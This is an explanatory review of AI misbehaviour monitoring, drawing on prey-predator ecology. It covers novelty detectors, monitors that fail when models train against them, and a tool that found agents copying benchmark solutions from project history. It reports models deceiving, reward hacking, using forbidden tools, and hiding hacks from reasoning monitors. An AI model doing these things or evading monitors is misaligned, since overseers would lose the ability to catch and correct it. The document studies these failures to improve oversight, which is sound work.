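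Trimmer and colleagues modelled the opposite problem, harmless newcomers that look dangerous, as tourists can to wildlife. In the model, an animal gains a unit of energy when it feeds and loses one when it hides, and it reproduces once it has stored enough. Real predators are present 10% of the time. When harmless newcomers that look just like predators appeared in 22.5% of situations, the animal's expected number of offspring fell by about 75%.

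The harmless newcomers also shortened the animals' lives, because animals that hid so often ran low on energy and then had to feed even when real predators might be near. Even after the animals had adjusted their thresholds and the amount of energy they stored before reproducing, reproduction was still more than 60% below its original level. Learning to tell the newcomers from predators would have helped much more. Monitors that pass flags to human reviewers raise a similar problem, because the time reviewers spend on harmless conversations is not available for real misbehaviour.

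### How MOOD's novelty detectors work

Feng and colleagues tested novelty detectors on MOOD's seven new kinds of misbehaviour, hoping to catch conversations that a guard model wrongly considers safe.

One detector measures perplexity, which is how badly a language model predicts a text. The researchers trained a model to predict safe conversations one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For a conversation of *n* tokens, the usual formula is

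perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th token before seeing it. If the model gives every token a probability of one in five, perplexity is 5. A conversation unlike the training data should have a higher perplexity.

Another detector uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the centre of a cloud of points, allowing for the cloud's shape. The points here are the guard model's final-layer activations at the last token of each conversation. Feng and colleagues fitted a multidimensional bell curve to the activations for safe training conversations. For a new conversation with activations **x**, the distance is

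D(**x**) = √((**x** − **μ**)ᵀ **Σ**⁻¹ (**x** − **μ**))

where **μ** is the average of the safe activations and **Σ** is their covariance matrix, which records how much they vary in each direction and how the directions vary together. Dividing by this variation makes a departure count for more in directions where safe conversations are nearly all alike. Suppose that safe activations typically vary by three units along the line from safe to unsafe and by one unit to the side. A conversation nine units further along the line is then at a distance of 3, but an insecure program nine units to the side is at a distance of 9.

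The researchers also tried using the highest score from an ensemble of five guard models. They hoped the models would disagree about unfamiliar conversations, so that at least one would give a high score.

To combine a guard model with a perplexity or Mahalanobis detector, they added the two scores:

combined score = guard score + λ × novelty score

The weight λ is necessary because the scores have different scales. Mahalanobis distances are typically 50 to 100, while the guard model's raw scores are much smaller. Feng and colleagues chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar misbehaviour at a 1% false alarm rate. They did not use the new kinds of misbehaviour to set it, so the test remained fair. When they used both novelty detectors, they put the two scores on a common scale and averaged them.

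An invented example shows what the sum can do. Let λ be 0.1 and the threshold 5.

| Conversation | Guard score | Distance | Combined score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and harmless | −3 | 60 | 3 | No |
| Flattering reply | −1 | 75 | 6.5 | Yes |
| Lie about a failed function call | −6 | 90 | 3 | No |

The lie is the most unfamiliar of the three, but the guard model rates it safe with such high confidence that the combined score stays below the threshold.

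### What the detectors added

The next table gives recall for monitors built on Gemma 2 9B, all at a 1% false alarm rate on ordinary safe conversations.

| New kind of misbehaviour | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% | 80.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% | 48.2% |
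| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% | 48.4% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% | 28.8% |
| Hidden tool use | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| Average | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% | 29.5% |

Using both detectors raised average recall on the new kinds from 31.3% to 39.2%. (The paper's averages, 38.8% and 45.7%, also include familiar misbehaviour.) Nearly all of the improvement came from the four kinds that the guard model already sometimes caught, and jailbreaks alone accounted for more than 40% of it. Using both made almost no difference on hidden tool use, missing tools and insecure code, where a second kind of monitor was most needed.

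Perplexity misses lies about function calls because it averages over the whole conversation. Suppose a conversation has 400 tokens, of which 390 are ordinary, with a perplexity of 5, and the ten that contain the lie have a perplexity of 500. The perplexity of the whole conversation is only about 5.6. A flattering reply in which every token is slightly unusual, with a perplexity of 8, scores higher. Feng and colleagues found this pattern in individual tokens, with many surprising ones in a sycophantic reply but very few in a conversation with a function call.

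The Mahalanobis detector does not average in this way, and it did best on all three difficult kinds of misbehaviour. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the largest relative gains came from kinds whose activations lay far from the line between safe and unsafe, but recall on those kinds started near zero and stayed below 4%. Feng and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a lie about a failed function call, but on Gemma 2 9B the combination with the Mahalanobis detector caught fewer than 3% of such conversations.

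One possible reason is that the guard model gives these conversations very low scores, as in the invented example. Another is that their activations at the last token do not differ enough from those of safe conversations. Reporting the guard score and the distance separately for each missed conversation would show which explanation is right.

The ensemble did slightly worse than a single guard model because its five members gave highly correlated scores. They had all trained on the same data, so they probably learned the same shortcuts and missed the same cases. Taking the highest of five scores also raises the scores of some harmless conversations, so the threshold has to be higher to keep false alarms at 1%.

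A small model with novelty detection can sometimes match a larger model without it. With both detectors, the smallest Qwen guard model (1.5 billion parameters) caught 29.9% of the new misbehaviour on average, compared with 28.5% for the 32-billion-parameter guard model alone. But the detectors raised the average for Gemma 2 27B by less than half a percentage point. Feng and colleagues suspect they did not train that model well, because they used the same settings for every size.

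The detectors' benefit also depends on how strict the threshold is, and they help least when a developer can tolerate very few false alarms. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, adding both detectors to the Gemma 2 9B guard model raised average recall from 33.7% to 35.5%. With a rate of 2%, adding the Mahalanobis detector alone raised it from 44.1% to 56.3%. These averages include familiar misbehaviour.

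### Harmless conversations in Swahili

The 1% false alarm rate holds only for familiar harmless conversations. Feng and colleagues found that the guard model alone flagged none of MOOD's harmless Swahili conversations, but it flagged 10.9% of them with the perplexity detector, 98.4% with the Mahalanobis detector and 97.8% with both.

The researchers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the Mahalanobis detector's training data. The false alarm rate on Swahili fell from 98.4% to 7.6%, and average recall on misbehaviour stayed the same. Developers could keep doing this by checking the unfamiliar conversations the detector flags and adding the harmless ones.

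A few examples can have a large effect because the detector divides distance by the typical variation among safe conversations. Suppose that 40,000 safe conversations typically vary by 0.1 units in some direction, and Swahili ones lie ten units away in that direction, which gives them a distance of 100. Adding 20 Swahili conversations to the safe set increases the typical variation to about 0.24 units, so the next Swahili conversation has a distance of only about 41.

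The correction could also hide misbehaviour, because any conversation that departs from the training data in the same direction now looks more familiar, whether or not it is harmless. MOOD has no harmful conversations in Swahili, so the test does not show whether the corrected detector would miss them. To find out, a developer would have to measure recall on harmful Swahili conversations before and after adding the 20 harmless ones.

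A less sensitive detector may sometimes be the better choice. Feng and colleagues also asked a general language model how certain it was that a conversation followed its written principles, and added its uncertainty to the guard score. The combined score raised average recall on the new kinds to 34.0%, less than the other combinations did, but flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But the method was unreliable across models, and with the smallest Qwen model it reduced average recall.

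### The cost in a million conversations

Suppose a system has a million conversations, 100 of which contain new kinds of misbehaviour, and recall matches the averages in MOOD. If all the harmless conversations resemble the training data, a 1% false alarm rate produces about 10,000 false alarms. The guard model alone catches 31 of the 100 bad conversations, and the version with both detectors catches 39 without adding false alarms.

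Now suppose that 1% of the harmless conversations are as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones.

| | Guard model alone | With both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad conversations caught, of 100 | 31 | 39 |
| False alarms among 989,901 familiar harmless conversations | 9,899 | 9,899 |
| False alarms among 9,999 unfamiliar harmless conversations | 0 | 9,779 |
| Total false alarms | 9,899 | 19,678 |
| False alarms per catch | 319 | 505 |

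The detectors roughly double the number of false alarms, adding about 1,200 for each of the eight extra bad conversations they catch. By the threshold rule, they are worth adding only if missing a bad conversation does at least 1,200 times as much harm as a false alarm. That may be true for an agent that could destroy a company's data, but not for a chatbot that flatters its users.

A developer willing to accept twice as many false alarms could instead lower the guard model's threshold. At a 2% false alarm rate, the guard model alone had an average recall of 44.1%, including familiar misbehaviour, close to its 45.7% with both detectors at 1%. In this example, most of the detectors' advantage disappears when the guard model alone is allowed as many false alarms as the combination.

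If the developer uses only the Mahalanobis detector and corrects it with 20 examples, the unfamiliar conversations produce about 760 false alarms instead of 9,840. This assumes that the conversations are all unfamiliar in the same way. Real traffic would include other languages, new file formats and unusual requests, and someone would have to notice and check each kind before correcting the detector.

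### What no novelty detector can learn

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) examined whether a better detector could recognise everything new in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, which extends their 2022 paper. In their mathematical setting, a detector trains only on familiar data and then sorts a mixture of familiar and new data. They call novelty detection learnable if some training method gets ever closer to the lowest possible error as the amount of training data grows, whatever the familiar and new data are.

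Researchers have proved that no method can tell new conversations from familiar ones without assumptions about the data. One obstacle is that the same conversation could be either. The best decision then depends on how often each happens, and the training data contain no information about the new conversations.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, proved that detecting new kinds of data can be impossible even when they never overlap with familiar data. Suppose a detector has seen harmless emails of 20 to 200 words and then receives one of 205 words. Harmless emails may sometimes reach 210 words, or every email longer than 200 words may be of a new kind. The detector makes the same decision in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. More examples would rule out some possibilities, but any finite number of examples leaves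 infinitely many others.

Detection becomes possible under stronger assumptions. One is that familiar and new data are always separated by more than some known distance. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts anything new, and its false alarms become rarer as more examples fill in the familiar region. If that region is also limited in size, a developer can calculate in advance how many examples are enough. Detection is also possible if the two kinds of data do not overlap and the density of one varies smoothly.

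Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because the data in common benchmarks happen to have such convenient properties. Fang and colleagues likewise conclude that different situations need different detectors.

A developer cannot check these assumptions for misbehaviour that nobody has seen. A clear gap is plausible for a conversation in a new language, but less so for a false report about a function call, which may differ from an honest one by only a few words. The gap also has to exist in what the detector measures, and averaging perplexity over a long conversation can hide a gap that was obvious in a single sentence. Even a detector that met every condition would only separate new conversations from familiar ones, so it would flag every harmless conversation in Swahili until someone trained it not to.

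## What changes when the watched system adapts to its monitor?

The red fox evolved without any contact with bandicoots, so if its scent meant little to them at first, that was by chance. MOOD's seven kinds of misbehaviour are new in the same way, because nothing had shaped them to get past the guard model.

Training can also select for new kinds of misbehaviour. Developers sometimes penalise a model during training when a monitor flags its behaviour. Ideally the model learns to behave well, but it may instead learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, because those aren't penalised. A monitor may still catch misbehaviour that is new by accident, but misbehaviour selected in this way survives training only if the monitor misses it.

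The comparison with naive prey fails here, because a monitor used in training faces a system that its own mistakes have helped to shape. A predator that evolved alongside its prey is a closer match for that system. Over many generations, it could evolve to vary the cues its prey rely on, such as the smell of its diet.

### Three rounds of selection

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of one type of misbehaviour, A, but only 10% of another, B. At first, 99% of a model's misbehaviour is type A, so the monitor's overall recall is about 94%. Out of 10,000 cases, it misses 495 of type A and 90 of type B. If training reinforces only the cases that the monitor misses, the next round of misbehaviour will have the same mix as those 585 cases, and B's share will rise from 1% to 15%. The table continues the calculation.

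| Rounds of training | Type A | Type B | Overall recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 1% | 94% |
| 1 | 85% | 15% | 82% |
| 2 | 23% | 77% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 98% | 11% |

Each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. If the monitor caught 99% of type A, each round would multiply the ratio by 90, so a monitor that catches more of the familiar type shifts the mix toward B faster.

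The monitor stays the same throughout, so a developer who tested it after the third round on cases collected before training would still measure 94% recall.

The example assumes that the model already produces type B occasionally, since otherwise there would be nothing to reinforce. It also assumes that the two types are about equally rewarding. If B's reward were less than an eighteenth of A's, B's share would shrink despite the monitor's blind spot. Finally, the example assumes that the monitor never changes and that misbehaviour divides into two fixed types, which real misbehaviour rarely does.

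### Why misbehaviour can fall and then rise

The table shows the mix of misbehaviour but not the amount, which depends on how well honest work pays. Let *r* be the monitor's recall on one type of misbehaviour, and let *g* be the reward for getting away with it, divided by the reward for honest work. If misbehaviour that the monitor catches earns nothing, the average reward for this type is (1 − *r*) × *g* times the reward for honest work. Training therefore makes it more common relative to honest work only if

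(1 − *r*) × *g* > 1

To spread, Type A would have to bring more than 20 times the reward of honest work, while Type B needs to bring only about 11% more than honest work.

In the next table, the model starts out misbehaving 10% of the time, with the same mix of types as before. In each round, a behaviour's share changes in proportion to its average reward.

| Rounds of training | Misbehaviour if it pays the same as honest work | Misbehaviour if it pays twice as much |
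|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 0.05% | 11% |
| 12 | 0.03% | 56% |

When misbehaviour earns no more reward than honest work, the penalty succeeds and the model hardly ever misbehaves, even though the monitor would catch only about a tenth of the misbehaviour that remains. Low recall after training therefore doesn't prove that the training failed.

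When misbehaviour earns twice as much reward, it falls for two rounds while type A disappears, then rises as type B spreads. A developer who stopped measuring after the second round would think the problem was nearly solved. Type B would stop spreading if the monitor caught half of it. The monitor's recall on the type it detects worst matters most here, and a good average can hide it.

### Deception under a fixed monitor

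Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, saw a fall and then a rise of this sort in real training. They worked with three small open models, of four to eight billion parameters, on three tasks:

- In a role-play, the model was a professional with a hidden goal or a mistake to hide, and a user asked about it.
- In a search task, the model answered questions and could use a forbidden source of correct answers.
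- In a shopping task, the model bought products and could use two forbidden tools that made the job easier.

The researchers first trained the models only to succeed, and in most settings the models deceived or broke the rules. They then continued training with various monitors in place. Under one fixed monitor, deception in the role-play and use of the forbidden source in the search task both declined at first, then rose sharply.

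Li and colleagues explain that a fixed monitor catches simple deception, but once the model is rewarded for a deception the monitor misses, training reinforces that deception until it dominates. They also describe a dilemma in choosing how strict to make a fixed monitor, because a strict one can stop the model from learning the task and a permissive one fails to detect the deception.

The search and shopping results are especially useful because the researchers could count each use of a forbidden source or tool directly, so nothing the model wrote could change the count. In the role-play, they relied on an LLM judge, which agreed with human reviewers on 93.3% of 480 samples.

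The experiment shows that a monitor can stop detecting misbehaviour in a model trained against it, but not how often this happens in large commercial models. The researchers also started with models that already deceived, so training could select for misbehaviour that was already present.

### When the evidence disappears from the text

Training can also make familiar misbehaviour harder to see without changing what the model does. Google reported an example in October 2026. According to Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The figures in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, come from a small training run that was not part of any production model.

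During training, terms related to hacking (taking shortcuts that exploit flaws in how a task is scored) became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone watching only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the model was improving.

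If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. The recall of a monitor that caught every openly discussed hack and no others would have fallen from 89% to 64%.

In a comparable run without the penalty on reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them, but it does not show that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which could have had other causes.

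In the three-round example, the type of misbehaviour changed, but here the monitor could fail on a type it could previously detect. Testing it on old transcripts would not reveal the problem, because they still contain the incriminating reasoning. The developer would need to test it on new hacks, identified from the solutions rather than the reasoning.

### Two ways to train against a probe

How a developer uses the monitor in training also matters. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) compares two methods:

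- **Reward shaping** lowers the reward for a response when the monitor flags it. The model learns which responses earned less.
- **A direct penalty** makes the monitor's score part of the quantity that training minimises. Training then adjusts the model's weights in whatever way lowers the score.

The researchers ran each version three times from different random starting points. Reward shaping kept hacking near zero in all six runs, three with a linear probe and three with a more complex monitor they had designed. It also produced more solutions that passed the tests honestly than training without a monitor did. So training against a monitor does not always teach a model to get past it.

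Direct penalties did much worse. The best ones held hacking down for roughly the first 300 steps, but hacking returned in 10 of the 12 runs with further training. By step 720, none of the monitors used for direct penalties flagged the ready-made hacking responses they were tested on at their original thresholds, even in the two runs where hacking had stayed low.

The responses were supplied, so a switch to a new kind of hack cannot explain why the monitors failed. A more likely explanation is that training changed how the model represented hacking internally, so the evidence no longer appeared in the place the monitors were set up to check. The low level of hacking in the last two runs therefore did not show that the monitors still worked. The researchers suggest resetting the thresholds or updating the monitors as training proceeds, but have not tested either.

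A developer can easily run the same check by keeping a fixed set of known bad responses and passing them through the latest version of the model and its probe. This would reveal a change in the model's activations, but not a shift towards a type of misbehaviour that the set doesn't include.

Selection by monitors is one of several things that could make AI systems harder to oversee. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening in the frontier models UK AISI tests, some faster than AISI had expected.

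### The leopard's coat

Ambush predators are under similar pressure, because they go hungry if prey notice them early. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* explains that predator camouflage first evolved to keep prey from detecting predators, by blending them into vegetation and dappled light. A leopard's rosettes, the broken rings on its coat, are an example.

Reed College's *Why Do Animals Have Camouflage?* describes an experiment in which the biologists Stankowich and Coss (2007) tested how deer in California respond to such a coat. They showed the deer life-size models of a puma, a tiger, a leopard and another deer, all in open terrain, and timed how long each deer took to stamp a hoof or begin walking away in alarm.

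The deer reacted fastest to the puma, which hunts them, and next fastest to the tiger, though the difference between the two was not statistically significant. They reacted to the leopard no faster than to the model deer. Neither tigers nor leopards live in California, so unfamiliarity alone cannot explain why the deer treated them differently. The researchers suggest that the leopard's spotted coat made it hard for the deer to recognise the shape of a cat.

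The deer's ancestors may once have recognised spotted cats. *A Review of Cervidae Visual Ecology* attributes the loss of this ability to the disappearance of spotted predators from the deer's range within the last 600,000 years. Sambar and chital, two Asian deer that leopards still hunt, readily notice the leopard's coat. Prey that keep evolving alongside a predator can come to recognise it by the pattern that once hid it.

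This history is plausible but uncertain. The Asian deer are different species, and the leopard model differed from the tiger and the puma in more than its pattern. Prey also do not always lose a defence when the danger disappears. The same review cites Père David's deer as a counterexample. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* notes that after about 800 years in captivity, with few or no ticks around them, these deer still groom themselves in ways that remove ticks.

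The leopard's coat evolved among other prey but still fooled Californian deer, presumably because all these animals look for similar things. This raises the question of whether a model that learns to get its misbehaviour past one monitor will also get it past a second monitor that it never trained against.

### Keeping a monitor out of training

Common advice is to keep at least one monitor out of training, so that its flags never affect what the model learns. OpenAI has argued against putting training pressure on a model's written reasoning, and *Scaling "Thinking"*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Google's Jack Rae, discusses this position. Google follows a similar policy, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental penalty as an example of why.

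In the three-round example, suppose the developer also has a second monitor that catches 60% of each type of misbehaviour, while the first initially catches 94%. After the watched system trains against the first monitor for three rounds, that monitor catches 11% of misbehaviour and the second still catches 60%. The developer can also tell that something has gone wrong, because the second monitor now flags many cases that the first one misses.

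But keeping the second monitor out of training helps only if it doesn't share the first one's blind spot. If it also caught 95% of type A and 10% of type B, its recall would fall to 11% too, even though the model never trained on its flags. Monitors trained on the same data may share blind spots, as the five guard models in Feng and colleagues' ensemble probably did. A monitor that reads a different channel, such as an agent's actions instead of its reasoning, is more likely to have different ones.

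A developer's decisions can also select for misbehaviour that the monitor misses. If one version of a model commits 100 acts of type A and another commits 300 of type B, the first monitor would flag 95 acts by the first version and only 30 by the second. A developer who released the version with fewer flags would choose the one that misbehaves three times as often, even if neither had trained against the monitor. Each such choice exerts far less selection pressure than thousands of training steps, but repeating it over many versions could have a similar effect. The monitor's judgements can also affect training if the developer removes flagged conversations from deployment records and trains the next model on the rest.

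The main drawback of keeping a monitor out of training is that the developer can't use its flags to train the model. If the monitor detects that a model lies about failed function calls, the quickest remedy would be to penalise the model each time it is flagged. The developer must instead find and fix the cause of the lies, for example by changing a task that rewards them, and the model keeps lying in the meantime. Keeping out the best monitor also leaves a weaker one to guide training.

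### Updating the monitor

The alternative is to train the monitor alongside the model, as Li and colleagues did. After the model acts, the monitor reads the whole record and either reports no deception or makes an accusation. To make an accusation, it must quote the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence from the record and explain how the evidence supports the accusation. Simple text matching checks that the quotations are real. A third language model, the verifier, which does not change during training, then judges whether the evidence supports the accusation. Training rewards the monitor for accusations that pass both checks and penalises the model for them. The monitor learns faster than the model so that it can keep up.

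To measure the effect of updating the monitor, the researchers repeated the training with the same system but kept the monitor fixed. The next table compares the two runs.

| Model | Deception in role-play, fixed → updated | Use of the forbidden source in search, fixed → updated | Shopping success without forbidden tools, fixed → updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 60% → 6% | 48% → 0% | 0% → 67% |
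| Qwen3-4B | 22% → 9% | 97% → 0% | 14% → 80% |
| Qwen3-8B | 97% → 7% | 25% → 0% | 81% → 86% |

Updating helped in every case, though it made little difference with Qwen3-8B in the shopping task, where the fixed monitor already worked well. Some of the role-play figures are imprecise; the 60% for Gemma, for instance, has a margin of 37 points either way. A smaller monitor with three billion parameters oversaw Qwen3-8B about as well, although it caught less during training and usually needed more updates.

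The method shifts much of the difficulty to the verifier, which has to reward the monitor for being right. Suppose a correct accusation should score 1, a correct report of no deception 0, and anything else −1. Li and colleagues prove that the monitor still learns to tell the truth if the verifier's average score for any report is off by less than 0.5, provided the penalties are also large enough to outweigh the gains from deception. The limit comes from honest runs, where the correct report should score one point more than a false accusation. If the verifier scored the correct report 0.6 too low and the false accusation 0.6 too high, they would get −0.6 and −0.4, and the monitor would learn to accuse honest models.

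When the researchers weakened the verifier in either of two ways, the model ended up breaking the rules almost every time. The verifier rejected 87% of valid accusations when they removed its reasoning step, and accepted 51% of invalid ones when they removed the text matching instead. The verifier is also fixed, so the model and the monitor could both learn to exploit its mistakes with longer training, though the experiments do not show whether they would.

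Developers can combine the two approaches by updating the monitor that supplies the penalties and keeping another measure out of training to check the result. Li and colleagues' count of forbidden tool use served as that separate measure in the search and shopping tasks, and it could show a rise in rule-breaking that the fixed monitor was missing.

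## How are new kinds of misbehaviour found, and how fast can a detector learn them?

SWE-bench is a test in which AI agents repair real faults in software. In some versions of the test, the project's change history mistakenly included the official repair, and some agents looked it up and copied it. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, showed one of these lookups to Claude Opus 4.6, acting as an LLM judge, and asked whether it was suspicious. The judge called it "a routine investigation step". When they explained that some agents copied repairs this way, the judge flagged the same lookup immediately.

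This is a single example, and the judge saw only the lookup, not the rest of the agent's work. Programmers often have good reasons to consult a project's history, and the researchers did not report whether the judge would also flag honest lookups after being given their explanation. The explanation may have helped the judge tell copying from honest work, or it may only have made the judge more likely to flag any use of the history. Either way, someone had to discover the copying before anyone could describe it to the judge.

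### Comparing groups of agents

Zhong and colleagues built a program, also called Hodoscope, to help people make such discoveries. It compares groups of agents, such as several models taking the same test, and shows human reviewers what one group does more often than the others. The reviewers decide what counts as misbehaviour. The researchers reason that misbehaviour is seldom spread evenly across groups, because a strong model may find a trick that weaker ones miss, and a flaw in one test changes a model's behaviour only on that test.

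The program works in five steps:

1. It splits each agent's record into single actions, such as running a command or editing a file.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for its likely reason. The summary leaves out the names of projects and files, so that searching for a function looks the same in any project.
3. A second model turns each summary into a list of 3,072 numbers, called an embedding. Similar summaries get similar lists.
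4. A method called t-SNE uses these lists to place every action on a flat map, with similar actions close together. Hodoscope repeats points from the smaller groups during this step, so that the largest group does not dictate the layout.
5. The program estimates how densely each group's actions cover each part of the map, and compares the groups.

The comparison in the last step is a subtraction:

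Δ_g(*p*) = *f*_g(*p*) − (1/(*K* − 1)) × Σ *f*_g′(*p*)

Here *f*_g(*p*) is the density of group *g*'s actions at point *p*, *K* is the number of groups, and the sum runs over all groups except *g*. Suppose three models have densities of 0.12, 0.02 and 0.04 at some point. The difference for the first model is 0.12 minus the average of the other two, or 0.09. Hodoscope colours such areas red, and a reviewer clicks on a few red points to read what the agent did.

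Hodoscope can also rank the actions for a reviewer who would rather read a list. It puts the most distinctive action first, then scores each remaining action by multiplying its distinctiveness by its distance from the nearest action already on the list. This is meant to keep the reviewer from reading the same trick repeatedly.

Unlike a novelty detector, which looks for the unfamiliar, Hodoscope can pick out a habit that one model repeats constantly.

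### A flaw that nobody had reported

Zhong and colleagues used Hodoscope to compare 15 models on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the designers have removed from a project. For one model, MiniMax-M2.5, a cluster of history lookups stood out on the map. The designers had left the original code in each project's history, and the model was copying it from there. The researchers told the test's maintainers, who removed the history and reran the models.

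| Model | Score before the fix | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% |

MiniMax-M2.5 also took nearly four times as long after the fix, as expected if it now had to write the code itself. The evidence for the last three models is weaker. All the scores are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that the test has 16 tasks and that each of these models passed only two fewer after the fix. Chance differences between runs could explain part of that drop.

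To measure how much reading Hodoscope saves, the researchers added two known kinds of cheating. In one, a model called iQuest-Coder-V1 copied repairs on SWE-bench. The other came from ImpossibleBench, whose tasks an agent can pass only by cheating, for instance by rewriting the tests that check its work. The table shows the average number of actions a reviewer had to read to reach the first clear case.

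| Test | Share of actions that were clear cheating | Hodoscope | Without comparing groups | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench | 1.1% | 4 | 62 | 91 |

Hodoscope reduced the work by a factor of 6 to 23 compared with reading in random order. But comparing groups, the program's central idea, made a large difference only on ImpossibleBench. On the other two tests, a version that started with each model's most frequent actions did almost as well.

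The summaries mattered more on SWE-bench. Without them, a reviewer had to read 31 actions, about as many as when reading in random order, probably because the map grouped actions by project. Older and cheaper models for summarising and embedding gave similar results. Even with the more expensive models, processing the nearly 12,000 SWE-bench actions cost about $35.

These counts make the task look easier than it would be in practice. They cover only the group that the researchers knew had cheated, while a reviewer with 15 unfamiliar models would have to look through all of them. The reviewer must also recognise the misbehaviour, and a person could treat a history lookup as routine, as the judge did. The map helps by showing that one model does this far more often than the rest, which is information the judge did not have.

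### What a comparison cannot show

Hodoscope's main weakness is that it misses misbehaviour that is equally common in every group. If all three models in the earlier example had a density of 0.12, the difference would be zero for each, and nothing would turn red. If all 15 models had copied from the history equally often, the Commit0 flaw would not have stood out. A different comparison, such as with the same models on a test without the flaw, might still have revealed it. But that comparison would also miss a habit that the models show on every task.

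Zhong and colleagues add that very rare misbehaviour may not form a visible cluster. An agent that sends customer data to an outsider once in 10,000 tasks would leave a single dot on a crowded map. Hodoscope also places each action on the map separately, so it could miss misbehaviour that a reader would notice only by comparing two steps, such as a failed function call and a later claim that the call succeeded.

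Many red areas will turn out to be harmless, because models also differ in legitimate ways. For example, one may use a different method to find bugs. Zhong and colleagues accept this as a consequence of using a program that makes no assumptions about what is wrong, and they leave the reviewer to decide which areas are harmful.

### One lesson for a pupfish

Once someone has found a first case, the next problem is how much a detector can learn from it. Many fish species learn to fear an unfamiliar sight, smell or sound after a single pairing with an alarm cue, according to Wisenden, Anderson and colleagues (2023) in *Acquired predator recognition via epidermal alarm cues but not dietary alarm cues*.

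Wisenden and colleagues studied pupfish from the Death Valley region of California, which have lived without fish-eating fish for about 10,000 years. They tested whether these pupfish could learn to fear largemouth bass, a predator that people have introduced to other desert waters. A pupfish might learn that a bass is dangerous from the alarm cue in another pupfish's torn skin, or from traces that a bass gives off after digesting a pupfish. The researchers trained each of 48 fish once, then tested it a day or two later with the smell of bass that had eaten only earthworms.

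| Lesson | Reaction during the lesson | Reaction to bass in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Smell of worm-fed bass, with plain water | Served as the control | Served as the control |
| Smell of worm-fed bass, with alarm cue from skin | Moved less and swam lower | Moved less and swam lower |
| Smell of bass that had eaten pupfish | No clear difference from the control | No clear difference from the control |

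One lesson with skin cue therefore worked, even though the pupfish had lived without such predators for thousands of years. The result for diet is less certain, because there were only 16 fish in each group. In the test, the fish that had smelled pupfish-eating bass swam at a depth not clearly different from that of either other group, so they may have learned a little. Their test was also harder, because the bass's diet had changed since the lesson, and some fish, such as damselfish, pay close attention to a predator's diet. But these pupfish had not reacted to the smell of digested pupfish in the first place, so the lesson probably contained nothing to frighten them.

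Bass suck in small fish whole, which releases little skin cue, so a bass could eat one pupfish after another without teaching the survivors anything. Wisenden and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why the Santa Cruz pupfish declined so rapidly after bass arrived. The Pahrump poolfish, another desert species, does not react even to skin cue from its own kind, so training it with that cue would presumably fail.

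A developer also needs some sign that a case was bad. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer complains, and the developer can label the record and retrain the monitor. But there may be no complaint if the agent quietly copies the database to an outsider. The record then stays among the harmless examples, and the next version of the monitor may learn to treat such copying as harmless.

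### Training prey with real predators

Conservationists would like to teach whole populations to recognise predators before releasing them. In Australia, foxes and cats caused about 80% of failed attempts to reintroduce mammals, according to *Harnessing natural selection to tackle the problem of prey naïveté* (2015), by Katherine Moseby, Daniel Blumstein and Mike Letnic. Training in captivity has mostly relied on imitations of danger, such as water pistols, rubber bands and stuffed predators on wheels.

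This training often changes how animals behave, but few researchers have checked whether it keeps them alive. Moseby and colleagues found that where trained animals did survive better, the predators were native rather than introduced. One of these successful efforts trained houbara bustards with live predators.

Moseby and colleagues therefore proposed letting wild prey live with a small number of real predators inside a fenced reserve or on an island. Some prey would learn from attacks that they survived or saw. Others would die, and the survivors would pass on whatever had helped them, including traits that no researcher had thought to measure. The proposal includes several precautions:

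- The predators would be sterile and wear radio collars, so that managers could find and remove them.
- A neighbouring area would hold an untouched population as insurance.
- Managers would decide beforehand how far prey numbers could fall before the experiment stopped.
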